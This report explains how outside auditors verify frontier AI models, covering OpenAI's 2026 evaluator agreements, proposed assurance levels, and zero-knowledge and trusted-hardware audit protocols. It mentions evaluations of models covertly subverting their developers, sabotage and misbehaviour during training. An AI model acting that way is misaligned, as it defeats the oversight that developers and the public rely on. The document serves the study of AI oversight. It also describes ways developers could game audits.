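In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match a pledge by Anthropic to embed outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI announced its first agreements, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These resources include source code, training data, monitoring systems, versions of models saved during training, and discussions with staff. Each assessor's access depends on its task.

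*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, from the newsletter thezvi, reproduces much of what OpenAI and Apollo published about the terms. Most of the work concerns alignment, meaning whether models act as their developers intend.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Agreed claims, models and periods |
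| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, selected models, no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

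METR can set its own priorities within the training run. It has also provisionally agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring again, but the two sides have not settled the scope.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The claim about internal use will be especially hard to confirm because a single overlooked case would make it false and Apollo will see only part of the record.

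OpenAI can withhold material for security, intellectual property or technical reasons. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), OpenAI agreed not to hide data merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can speak only to employees whom OpenAI selects, and it must send any follow-up on confidential information through the company. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that Apollo may suggest interviewees.

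Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Apollo can publish a claim from an employee interview only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so.

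These terms are better for readers than the summer pilot's, because readers will at least learn that something is missing and why it matters. Readers still won't be able to check a conclusion if OpenAI has redacted the evidence for it.

Mother Jones argues that the assessments are not independent, because OpenAI has so much say over what the assessors see and, in many cases, approves their team members. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which the article discloses.) It contrasts the terms with METR's view that evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. thezvi praises the choice of assessors and considers the investigations valuable, but agrees the access falls well short of Altman's promise. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the same.

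thezvi also points out that none of the four initial assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A second assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027, may go some way towards this, as it would cover how test results inform decisions to release a model.

### What the White House Accord and existing laws cover

OpenAI also says the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ITPro quotes the company describing these commitments as an agreement to independent assessments of its safety controls. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board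 committee. A company can keep a promise to hire an auditor without publishing any of the auditor's evidence, and a voluntary accord gives outsiders no legal right to demand that evidence.

Laws can set firmer requirements, but an auditor who checks a company only against the law won't look for risks the law leaves out. Brundage and colleagues compared several texts with the risks they think auditors should examine. They found that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act fully cover information security, but only partly cover deliberate misuse and unintended behaviour by AI systems. Neither covers what they call emergent social phenomena, such as users becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act fully covers the first three risks and partly covers emergent social phenomena. A company could therefore pass an accurate audit under the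 two state laws while its product harmed users in a way the auditor had no duty to look for.

### AI Assurance Levels

Because audits vary widely in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An audit's level is meant to let readers know how confident the auditor is and how much the auditor had to take on trust.

An AAL-1 (limited assurance) audit typically takes a few weeks to a few months and concentrates on one system. The auditor tests several versions through a programming interface, with the safeguards on and off, and sees a little non-public information. This can reveal dangerous capabilities that show up under standard tests, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. But the auditor largely accepts what the company tells it and cannot detect deliberate concealment. If an auditor tested Model A for three weeks and reported 12%, it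 would be taking the developer's word that the model behind the interface was Model A. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that such an audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000.

An AAL-2 audit, which provides moderate assurance, takes months or longer and relies mainly on evidence the auditor gathers itself. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, reads internal records, interviews staff from several departments and confirms that the model it examined is the one in use. The auditor can catch carelessness and cherry-picked test results, but still assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving it. The estimated cost is $1 million or more.

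At AAL-3 (high assurance), several auditors work over a number of years, with authority to examine any system or decision. They monitor the company continuously and account for its computing power, so it would struggle to hide a major training run. Someone other than the company must pay them. The auditors should uncover most concealment, but they still have to assume that their monitoring works and that at least one of them is honest and competent.

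AAL-4, very high assurance, is meant to withstand a company with ample resources that takes every opportunity to cheat. Several separately chosen teams would make unannounced inspections, examine hardware for tampering and use logs that reveal any alteration. Whistleblowers could earn rewards for reporting undeclared computing power. Brundage and colleagues call this "treaty-grade" and suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety. These auditors could still miss an entirely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography. Audits at either of the top two levels might cost several million dollars a year.

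In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at AAL-1. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits to reach that level. Most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 could be achievable by mid-2026 and recommended it as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if significant investment began soon. Apollo's four months at OpenAI, with access to training data and staff, look closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1. But an AAL-2 audit also examines the company's practices more broadly, and Apollo's assessment covers only its four claims.

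The levels describe the auditor's confidence, which readers share only if they trust the auditor. Brundage and colleagues partly address this by proposing that an oversight body receive the unredacted reports and inspect the audits themselves. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees accounting firms in the United States. This would help people who trust that body, such as most domestic regulators. A foreign government might not trust it, and would then need the kind of hardware and cryptographic evidence that appears at AAL-4.

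### The case for trusting an auditor's judgement

Some of the most important parts of an audit cannot produce such evidence. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can assess a system correctly and still be wrong about the company. For example, the developer may run a riskier model internally than the one it sells, or protect its public product well but leave the model's weights exposed elsewhere. To judge how likely this is, an auditor must understand who is responsible for what, how staff produced the documents it is reading and what incentives they had. Interviews may reveal a habit of cutting corners that appears in no written policy. Brundage and colleagues also draw the lesson from financial auditing that professional judgement is indispensable.

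Suppose the developer of Model A requires a manager to approve the safety tests before each release. A digital signature can show that the manager approved them, but not whether the manager read the results or would have felt able to refuse a week before the launch. An experienced auditor could form a view by talking to the manager and the people who ran the tests, and looking at what happened the last time someone raised a concern. There is no agreed formula for turning this evidence into a yes or no, so there is no computation for a cryptographic proof to cover.

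Two competent auditors could also reach different views, and an auditor can be too deferential. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about excessive self-certification under commercial pressure. Someone who relies on an audit but cannot check a judgement in it can still ask who paid the auditor, whether a second team independently reached the same view, and who chose the people the auditor interviewed (in Apollo's case, OpenAI will choose them).

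## Proving a test result with zero-knowledge proofs

A developer computes Model A's score by running the model's code and weights on 500 questions and applying a marking rule to the answers. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer can show that it did this computation correctly, using the weights it committed to, without revealing those weights. This method doesn't apply to findings that can't be computed, such as whether a manager felt free to delay a release.

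### What the proof guarantees

The prover makes the proof, and the verifier checks it. For Model A, the developer is the prover because it holds the weights, and any relying party can be the verifier.

Zero-knowledge proofs have three defining properties. Completeness means an honest prover can always produce a valid proof, one that passes the verifier's check. Soundness means a dishonest prover has almost no chance of producing a valid proof of a false claim. For example, if Model A's committed weights give 150 correct answers, the developer cannot produce a valid proof that they give 60 unless it has enough computing power to break the underlying cryptography. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns nothing about the secret inputs beyond what the claim and the public inputs reveal.

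Most zero-knowledge proof systems for AI models use a type of proof called a zk-SNARK. These proofs are succinct, meaning small and quick to check. They are also non-interactive, so the prover can publish a single file without having to answer each verifier's questions. A regulator and a rival state could check the same file years apart without the developer's help.

A short check can be reliable because two different polynomials (expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 1) of degree d have the same value at no more than d points. The prover's software encodes the record of the computation as polynomials that must satisfy certain equations. If the record contains even one mistake, the two sides of some equation are different polynomials and differ at almost every point, so the verifier only needs to test the equations at one random point. With polynomials of degree one million and about 2^254 points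 to choose from, the chance that this test misses a mistake is less than 1 in 10^70. The prover must not be able to choose the point, so the software usually derives it from a hash of everything the prover has already committed to.

### Turning a model into equations

Proof software works with whole numbers (strictly, remainders after division by a large prime) and a few kinds of equation. The developer therefore has to convert the model into an arithmetic circuit, which is a long list of additions, multiplications and other small steps, each with an equation that its inputs and output must satisfy.

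Suppose one small part of a model multiplies its two inputs, 3 and 1, by the weights 0.25 and −0.5, adds the products, and replaces any negative result with zero. The answer is 0.25. To remove the decimals, the converter multiplies the weights by 100, which gives 25 and −50. The circuit then has three steps:

- a = 25 × 3 = 75
- b = a + (−50 × 1) = 25
- c = the larger of b and 0 = 25, which stands for 0.25.

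The developer keeps the weights and the intermediate values a and b secret. The proof shows that the developer knows weights and intermediate values that satisfy all three equations, and that the weights match the published hash. If the developer claimed that c was 40, no intermediate values could satisfy the equations with those weights.

Steps other than addition and multiplication are harder to prove. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) uses two conditions to prove that m is the larger of p and q. The equation (m − p)(m − q) = 0 forces m to equal one of them, and a second check confirms that neither m − p nor m − q is negative. A chain of such comparisons can show that a language model chose its most probable next token. For functions such as exponentials, the software lists the permitted pairs of inputs and outputs in a table,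 and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table.

Using whole numbers also causes rounding errors, including in softmax, the function language models use to turn raw scores into probabilities. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues give an example in which the correct probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. With numbers scaled up by 1,000, a naive conversion gives 0 and 1. A simple fix gives 1/4 and 1/2, which are both a quarter too low. The researchers get a more accurate result by scaling the exponentials a second time before dividing.

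### From single answers to a proven score

South and colleagues built a method for proving a whole test result from such circuits. For Model A, it would work as follows.

The developer first saves the model in a standard file format. A toolkit called ezkl, which some of the researchers helped develop, converts the file into a circuit and produces two keys. The developer uses the proving key, which can be very large, to make proofs. The developer publishes the verification key, a file of a few kilobytes that anyone can use to check the proofs.

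This setup relies on public parameters that people create from secret random numbers. Anyone who knew all the secrets could forge proofs, so many people contribute in turn, and the result is safe if at least one of them destroys their secret. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point to an existing set of parameters with more than 75 contributors. A state that trusted none of them could add its own contribution or insist on a proof system that needs no secret setup.

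The developer runs Model A on the test in the ordinary way and records the answers. It then makes a proof for each answer, with the question as a public input and the weights as a secret one. The circuit also computes the hash of the weights, so each proof shows that the answer came from weights with that hash. This prevents the developer from attaching Model A's hash to answers from a weaker model.

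A language model produces one token at a time, and in this method each token needs its own proof. The developer runs the model first, so it already has the complete answer and can prove all the tokens in parallel. South and colleagues call this approach "predict, then prove". Earlier work had treated running the model and proving the result as a single step. Separating them lets a user get the answer immediately and the proof seconds, minutes or longer afterwards. An auditor can usually wait, but a doctor may have to act on an answer before its proof arrives.

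Finally, the developer combines the proofs. South and colleagues describe three ways to do this, which differ mainly in what they disclose.

| Method | What readers can see | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Put all the proofs in one bundle | Every answer, from which they can calculate the score themselves | Very little |
| Make one further proof that all the others are valid | Every answer, but with only one proof to check | A large additional circuit |
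| Make a further proof that also calculates the score | Only the score | A circuit written for the particular test, whose scoring code somebody must review |

Publishing every answer lets readers look for problems that the developer did not test for. South and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system whose good overall accuracy hides much better results for white and male faces. A reader could discover this from the full outputs but not from the proven average alone. However, a competitor could use the published answers to train a copy of the model. Model A's 60 correct answers on hazardous chemistry could also be dangerous, so its developer would need the method that reveals only the score.

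Model A's questions are secret too, so the public would see only their hash. South and colleagues acknowledge that a score on an unknown test means little on its own and suggest separately proving facts about the questions.

A zero-knowledge proof can hide the test questions from the public, but whoever makes the proof needs both the questions and the model's weights. So either the auditor gives its questions to the developer, and may be unable to reuse them on the developer's next model, or the developer gives its weights to the auditor. Secure hardware can avoid this choice where it is trustworthy.

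### Challenging a single answer

The same keys work after the audit, so a user who doubts an answer can challenge the provider to prove that a model with the audited hash produces it. The proof costs far more than the answer did, so South and colleagues suggest that the user could pay for the challenge and receive a reward if the provider fails it. If a challenge costs $10 and one answer in a hundred comes from a substitute model that would fail, the reward must be at least $1,000 for a user who challenges answers at random to break even on average.

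South and colleagues acknowledge that a successful response to a challenge shows only that the provider has a model that can produce this answer from this input, not that the provider used that model at the time. A cheaper substitute model will often give the same answer to an easy question. Challenges on many varied inputs make it less plausible that a substitute produced all the answers.

### What South and colleagues could prove in 2024

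South and colleagues tested the method on models ranging from simple regressions to a small language model, nanoGPT. The table shows the resources needed to produce a single proof for each of five of these models.

| Model | Parameters | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 21 KB | 14 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 15 KB | 390 MB |
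| LSTM (an older type of sequence model) | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 41 KB | 4.1 GB |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 0.42 s | 1.9 MB | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 0.7 MB | 219 GB |

The image generator has four times as many parameters as nanoGPT, but its proof took about a twentieth of the time. Proving time depends on the number of operations, and nanoGPT performs more of them per parameter.

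The nanoGPT proof took 46 minutes and covered one token. If Model A were this small and each of its 500 answers had 50 tokens, the proofs would take about 2.2 years to run one after another. South and colleagues found that the size of the proving keys limited them more than anything else. Their main test machine had a terabyte of memory, mainly to hold these keys. They concluded that the method was not yet usable for the most advanced models.

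### ZkAudit and proofs of training

Proving a model's test score doesn't show how the model was trained. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues designed a protocol, ZkAudit, that proves a model's weights came from training on a particular hidden dataset. This stops a developer from training the model on one dataset and proving facts about another.

The developer first publishes a commitment to every item in the dataset. A public source of random numbers determines the order in which training uses the items, so the developer cannot choose an order that influences what the model learns. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, and the developer proves each step. After training, the developer publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

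Anyone can then propose an audit question, written as a function of the data and the weights. If the developer agrees to answer, it computes the function privately and publishes the result with a proof. For Model A, a useful question would be whether any of the 500 chemistry questions appeared in the training data.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested the protocol on three image datasets and one dataset of film ratings. For the images, they used versions of MobileNet v2, a compact image model. Proving one training step on one image with a full-sized version took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on numerical precision. Checking a proof took about 10 milliseconds.

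At the highest precision, the whole-number arithmetic lowered accuracy only slightly. The models reached 38.5% on photographs of skin diseases, compared with 39.0% for ordinary training, 79.7% compared with 80.4% on flowers, and 49.8% compared with 50.4% on cars. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues ran the full training but estimated the cost of proving it. They estimated $282 for the cheapest run that stayed within one percentage point of ordinary accuracy.

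The audits varied widely in cost. One tested whether a film recommender was secretly demoting an item by estimating the item's rank from random samples. This cost $0.42 for an estimate within 5 percentage points and $10.59 for one within 1 point. Checking 1,020 flower pictures for similarity to a copyright holder's work cost $108. The most expensive audit tested how the recommender would have behaved with different inputs or settings. This required proving two complete training runs and cost $8,456 in total.

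Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare that last figure with the $13 million average cost of a financial audit of an S&P 500 company. This comparison favors the protocol, because the recommender covered only 3,706 films and 6,040 users. The protocol does not protect against tampering with the data before the developer commits to it.

Proving every training step of a large language model would take vastly more computation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) instead proves how well a finished model performs on inputs that an auditor chooses, which is close to proving a test result. This is far more practical for large models because the computation needed does not depend on the length of training, but the proof does not link the data to the weights step by step, as ZkAudit's does.

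### The largest language models so far

Proofs now cover much larger models than nanoGPT. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares the published systems and includes its own measurements of several. The largest model in the comparison is Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, for which the company Attestable reports a proof. The largest language model with a peer-reviewed inference proof has 13 billion parameters, and a system called zkLLM produced that proof.

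| System | Model size | Proving speed | Checking time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable | 31 billion | 53 tokens per second on one H100 | 0.16–0.65 s | 4.4–7.9 MiB |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 s for 2,048 tokens on one A100 | 2.36 s (measured on a model with 7 billion) | Under 200 kB |
| DeepProve | 270 million | Up to 86 tokens per minute on a server without graphics processors | 1–3.7 s | 13–18 MB |

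The A100 and H100 are Nvidia processors for data centres. The systems use different hardware, rounding and security settings, so the table does not show which method is best.

Attestable's figures would be a major advance if accurate, but they come from a post on the company's own blog. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, noze's review of the published numbers, found that the post did not name the proof system or give a security analysis, total proving time or memory requirement. As of 12 August 2026, outsiders had nothing they could run to repeat the benchmark. Attestable described the results as early.

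Researchers have tested zkLLM, with mixed results. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that proving inference took 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues measured one layer of a model that size and estimated 25.5 minutes for the whole model, about four times as long. They used a revised version of the public code and artificial weights, and differences in set-up may explain much of the gap. Their test of DeepProve came closer to its published speed, reaching 57 tokens per minute on a server similar to the one on which its developers had reported 64.

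Developers of the most advanced models are also working on these proofs. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces a system called FlashProve. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could show users which model produced a response and help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

### Why proving is still slow

Proving takes much longer than running the model. Xia and colleagues found that proving a layer with zkLLM took 249 to 341 times as long as running it normally. AI processors are fast at approximate arithmetic with short numbers, while many proof systems need exact arithmetic with numbers of about 256 bits. The prover must also account for every intermediate value, and these values can take up far more space than the model.

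A proof can fail because it needs too much memory. DeepProve used 260 GB of a server's main memory to prove a 1,024-token input on a model with only 270 million parameters, and Xia and colleagues could not get it to work with 7 billion. *NanoZK* (2026) reduces the memory needed by proving each layer separately, and uses hashes to link the output of one layer to the input of the next. Different machines can then prove the layers at the same time, and each layer's proof is only a few kilobytes. However, *NanoZK* reports measurements of complete layers only up to a width of 128 numbers, while the smallest version of GPT-2, from 2019, has a width of 768.

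In *zkLLMPoT*'s tests, proving time grew more slowly than model size. For an input of 512 tokens, a model with 104 times as many parameters took 8.3 times as long to prove, 130.6 seconds compared with 15.7. These times cover only some of the model's operations, and the researchers interpolated part of them. In their tests on models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, softmax alone took more than half of the proving time, so a better way to prove softmax could reduce the total substantially.

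### What it would cost to prove Model A's score

For a rough estimate for Model A, suppose that each question, with its instructions, has 200 tokens and each answer has 50, which makes 125,000 tokens for the whole test. Also suppose that the model always chooses its most probable next token and that the auditor has committed to one run. Newer systems can prove a whole answer at once, so each question needs one proof. The estimate leaves out the setup and the final proof that adds up the marks.

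| | zkLLM's speed, 13 billion parameters | Attestable's speed, 31 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Proving time on one processor | 4.6 days | 39 minutes |
| Total size of the proofs | Up to 100 MB | 2.1–3.9 GiB |
| Total checking time | About 20 minutes | 1–5 minutes |

At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the zkLLM estimate is about $220. This is probably too high, because it counts 2,048 tokens for every question when each has only 250. The estimate based on Attestable's 53 tokens per second is probably less reliable, because it assumes that this speed includes all the work of proving and holds for short inputs.

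A leading developer's model could be much larger. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model with a trillion parameters would take about 21 hours at Attestable's speed, provided the proof fitted in memory. If the model also wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the total would rise to more than 18 days. Splitting the work across 100 processors would reduce that to less than five hours.

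Computing power may no longer be the main obstacle for short-answer tests, but it remains an obstacle for long tasks with tools. Attestable's system accepts at most about 16,000 tokens, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face produced transcripts of millions of tokens.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A company that regards its model's design as a trade secret, or a state that does not want a rival to copy it, might refuse to provide these proofs because they reveal part of the design. South and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit reveals the general architecture, such as whether the model is a transformer (the design behind most language models). They think future systems could hide some details, such as the number of layers in certain models, though this would make the proofs larger. ZkAudit likewise hides the weights but not the architecture.

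The proof also covers a rounded version of the model rather than the original. South and colleagues found that rounding could change outputs by a few percent when they gave up accuracy for speed. In a language model, a small change can make a different token the most probable one, which may change the rest of the answer. In Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' tests, one small image model scored 70.4% when the software rounded to the nearest number and 59.1% when it always rounded down. The developer of Model A wants a low score, so it might choose the cruder method. The auditor should therefore fix the rounding method in advance and compare the rounded model with the original on the same questions. Alternatively, the developer could sell the rounded version, so that the proof covers the model customers use.

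A developer could similarly exploit randomness. If Model A chooses its tokens partly by chance, the developer could generate twenty answers to each question and prove only that the model produced the worst one. Every proof would be valid. The circuit must therefore include the rule for choosing tokens and the seed that the two sides fixed together.

Even with all this fixed, the committed weights may belong to a model that nobody would use. Xia and colleagues describe research in which a provider chose weights that made a large model behave like a much smaller one. The architecture and number of parameters stayed the same, and the proof still passed. A developer could commit to such weights, prove a genuine score of 12%, and then sell a more capable model. Readers would also need evidence that the deployed model's weights match the audited hash.

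The software that makes and checks the proofs can also fail. In the version of zkLLM that Xia and colleagues tested, altered weights still passed the check because the code did not tie their values to the claim. The flaw was in the research code, not the mathematics, but it would have defeated the purpose of an audit. Anyone relying on the proofs needs to examine the verification software or write their own.

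Scoring can be harder to prove than inference. If Model A's test has a fixed answer key, the circuit can compare each answer with the key and count the matches. A programming test is more complicated, because a proof that hides the code the model wrote must also show that the code was run and gave the right output. If a second AI model marks the answers, the developer also needs a commitment to that model and proofs of its inference, which could roughly double the computation required. The proof can then confirm that the grader gave 60 marks, but not that the marking was accurate.

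A circuit cannot reproduce a human grader's judgement. The grader can sign each mark, and the final proof can show that the signed marks were added up correctly, but a relying party who doubts the grader needs to see some of the answers or ask another expert to mark them. The same problem arises when a model uses a tool such as web search. The proof can show what Model A did with the search results, but showing that the results were genuine requires other evidence.

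## Running the audit inside secure hardware

With a zero-knowledge proof of Model A's score, either the developer or the auditor has to reveal a secret to the other. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluations work well only if both sides can keep their material private, and that current methods protect evaluators especially poorly. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can protect both sides' material. It is a sealed part of a processor that shields code and data from the machine's owner and can report what it is running. The developer sends in the weights, the auditor sends in the questions, and only the score comes out. The model also runs at close to its normal speed. However, everyone who relies on the result has to trust the company that made the chip.

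### How a TEE hides data and identifies its software

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a dishonest cloud provider could cheat a customer. The provider could read the customer's data, or run a different program from the one the customer requested and send back false results.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) encrypts everything it holds in memory. The chip creates a new encryption key each time the TEE starts and destroys it when the TEE stops. The key stays in dedicated hardware that no software can read, so if the machine's owner copies the memory, they should get only scrambled data.

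Remote attestation deals with the second. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private signing key. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. As the TEE starts, the chip hashes each layer of software, from the firmware to the application, and signs the hashes to produce the attestation.

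*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes three checks that the relying party then makes. The signature must trace back to the manufacturer's certificate. The hashes must match the software that the relying party expects. The attestation must also include a new random number supplied by the relying party, because otherwise somebody could reuse an attestation made before they changed the software.

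Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tried these checks on a simulated security chip. The checking software accepted a good attestation, flagged one with a changed model hash, and detected a reused old one. It also rejected an attempt to attach a false outcome to a genuine attestation. Because the chip was simulated, the experiment shows that the logic works but not that real hardware is secure. Sokolov also warns that not every system includes the model in the hashes. If Model A's weights were missing from them, an attestation could be valid even though the auditor had tested the wrong model.

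A hash means little to someone who doesn't know which software it belongs to. Trask and colleagues therefore recommend reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the published source code gets an identical file with the same hash. A regulator could compile the code itself or ask someone it trusts to do so. One honest person publishing a different hash is enough to expose a substitution.

The relying party also needs to know that the software is safe. If it let an administrator log in after startup, the administrator could change the program after the chip had signed the hashes. The lowest layers of software are closed-source, so outsiders have to trust Intel or AMD for those.

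### The Attestable Audits protocol

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses these features in a complete audit procedure. The procedure has an optional preparation step, the audit itself, and a way for users to confirm that they are talking to an audited model.

Some TEEs cannot hold a large model, so the developer may need the preparation step. The developer uploads an encrypted copy of Model A, and the TEE shrinks it by quantisation (storing each weight less precisely). The TEE sends back the smaller model, also encrypted, and publishes an attestation with the hashes of both versions. Anyone can then check that the smaller model came from the original.

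Before the audit, the auditor and a regulator agree on the questions and the testing code. A new TEE starts, creates a pair of encryption keys, and attests that the public key is its own. The developer and the auditor each check this attestation. The developer then encrypts the weights, and the auditor encrypts the questions and code, so that only this TEE can read them. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which stops the model or the auditor's code from interfering with the rest of the software. It produces a single total, such as 60 out of 500, publishes it with an attestation that ties the total to the hashes of the model and the audit, and then shuts down.

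Users talk to the model in another TEE, which downloads the audit's attestations and loads the developer's model only if its hash matches the one in them. With each answer, the user receives an attestation that links the model, the audit result, the prompt and the answer. If Model A gave a user dangerous instructions despite its 12% score, the user could take this record to a regulator as evidence that the audit had missed something.

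Schnabl and colleagues set six security goals for the design:

| Goal | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Model verifiability | The attestation includes hashes of the model's weights and code |
| Audit verifiability | The result is tied to an approved version of the audit |
| Confidentiality | The weights and the audit data stay secret |
| Transparency | The hashes of the TEE's software, the model and the audit are public, and others can check how the software was built |
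| Statelessness | Nothing from one session remains for the next |
| Output verifiability | Users can confirm that an answer came from the audited model |

The threat model includes two kinds of adversary. A network adversary can intercept, alter or forge messages between the parties. A physical or privileged adversary controls the machine and may copy its memory, return it to an earlier state, or look for indirect signs of what the trusted execution environment is doing. The design does not fully protect the model from its users, who may be able to work out some of its secrets by sending it prompts.

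The procedure would catch several of the faults that could affect Model A's report. Schnabl and colleagues point out that it also prevents people from accidentally mixing up results or deploying the wrong version. But it confirms only what happened inside the TEE. Bicakci makes the same point about a funding agency that uses AI to assess grant applications. An attestation can show that the approved model read the unaltered application, but not that it made a good decision.

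### What the public log adds

The protocol publishes its attestations in a transparency log, a public list that its operator can add to but cannot edit unnoticed. In a simple design, each entry includes a hash of the one before it. Suppose the log records a score of 20% for Model A and the operator later changes it to 12%. The edit changes that entry's hash and every hash after it, so anyone who saved a recent hash will notice. The operator could still show different lists to different readers, so readers need to compare the lists they see.

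Whoever runs the machine controls its network connection, so they can keep a result from reaching the log. Schnabl and colleagues' analysis excludes attacks that only block communication. A developer that hosted its own audit might see an unwelcome score, block it, and start again with a different version of the model. Logging the start of each audit before the developer uploads anything would show that a result was missing, as would a registry of planned tests.

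### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, after quantising it to 4 bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), XSum (summarising news articles) and ToxicChat (prompts that may draw out offensive answers).

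They compared the TEE with three ordinary set-ups: one with the same number of processor cores, one with the same hourly cost, and one that ran the unquantised model on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs language models.

| | TEE | Same cores, no TEE | Same hourly price, no TEE | GPU, no TEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
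| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |

The paper reports that the prototype costs 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but its own prices imply about 48 times ($5.80 with the TEE, divided by $0.12 for the GPU). The 21.7 comes from dividing $2.61, the cost on an ordinary processor without a TEE, by $0.12. Using the TEE multiplies the cost by another 2.2.

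Most of that factor of 2.2 arose because the TEE used four of the machine's eight cores, so the researchers had to rent a machine twice as large. With the same number of cores, the TEE was only about 10% slower. The main expense was therefore running a language model on a CPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version with suitable GPUs could bring the overhead down to about five times.

Even the slow prototype would be affordable for a short test. If Model A were this small and its test used 125,000 tokens, as in the earlier estimate for zero-knowledge proofs, the run would take about 19 hours and cost about $7. The earlier estimate was about $220 with zkLLM, though for a model with 13 billion parameters.

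The lower MMLU score is a more serious concern for an audit. Chance explains some of it, since the same quantised model scored from 48.6% to 52.6% in its three set-ups. Formatting probably explains more, because the model scored 57.4% in the TEE when the researchers left out answers that their software could not read. The two versions performed almost identically on ToxicChat, giving toxic answers to 2.4% of prompts in the TEE and 2.6% on the GPU.

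But the attestation from the preparation step shows where the smaller model came from, not that it behaves like the original. As with the rounding in zero-knowledge proofs, a developer that wants a low score could benefit from a cruder version. The auditor should therefore compare the two versions or insist on hardware that can hold the full model.

### TEEs on graphics processors

Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU with TEE features, and later Nvidia chips have them too. The auditor normally combines the GPU with a TEE on the main processor, so that data stays encrypted as it moves between the two.

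Measurements of the slowdown vary, but most are small:

- Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that H100s processed 4–8% fewer tokens per second in confidential mode. The gap narrowed as they gave the GPU longer inputs and more requests at a time.
- *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the newer H200, with a high overhead for small jobs and a lower one for large jobs.
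- Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of 1–3% on the B200 with well-chosen settings, and 30–40% with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business.

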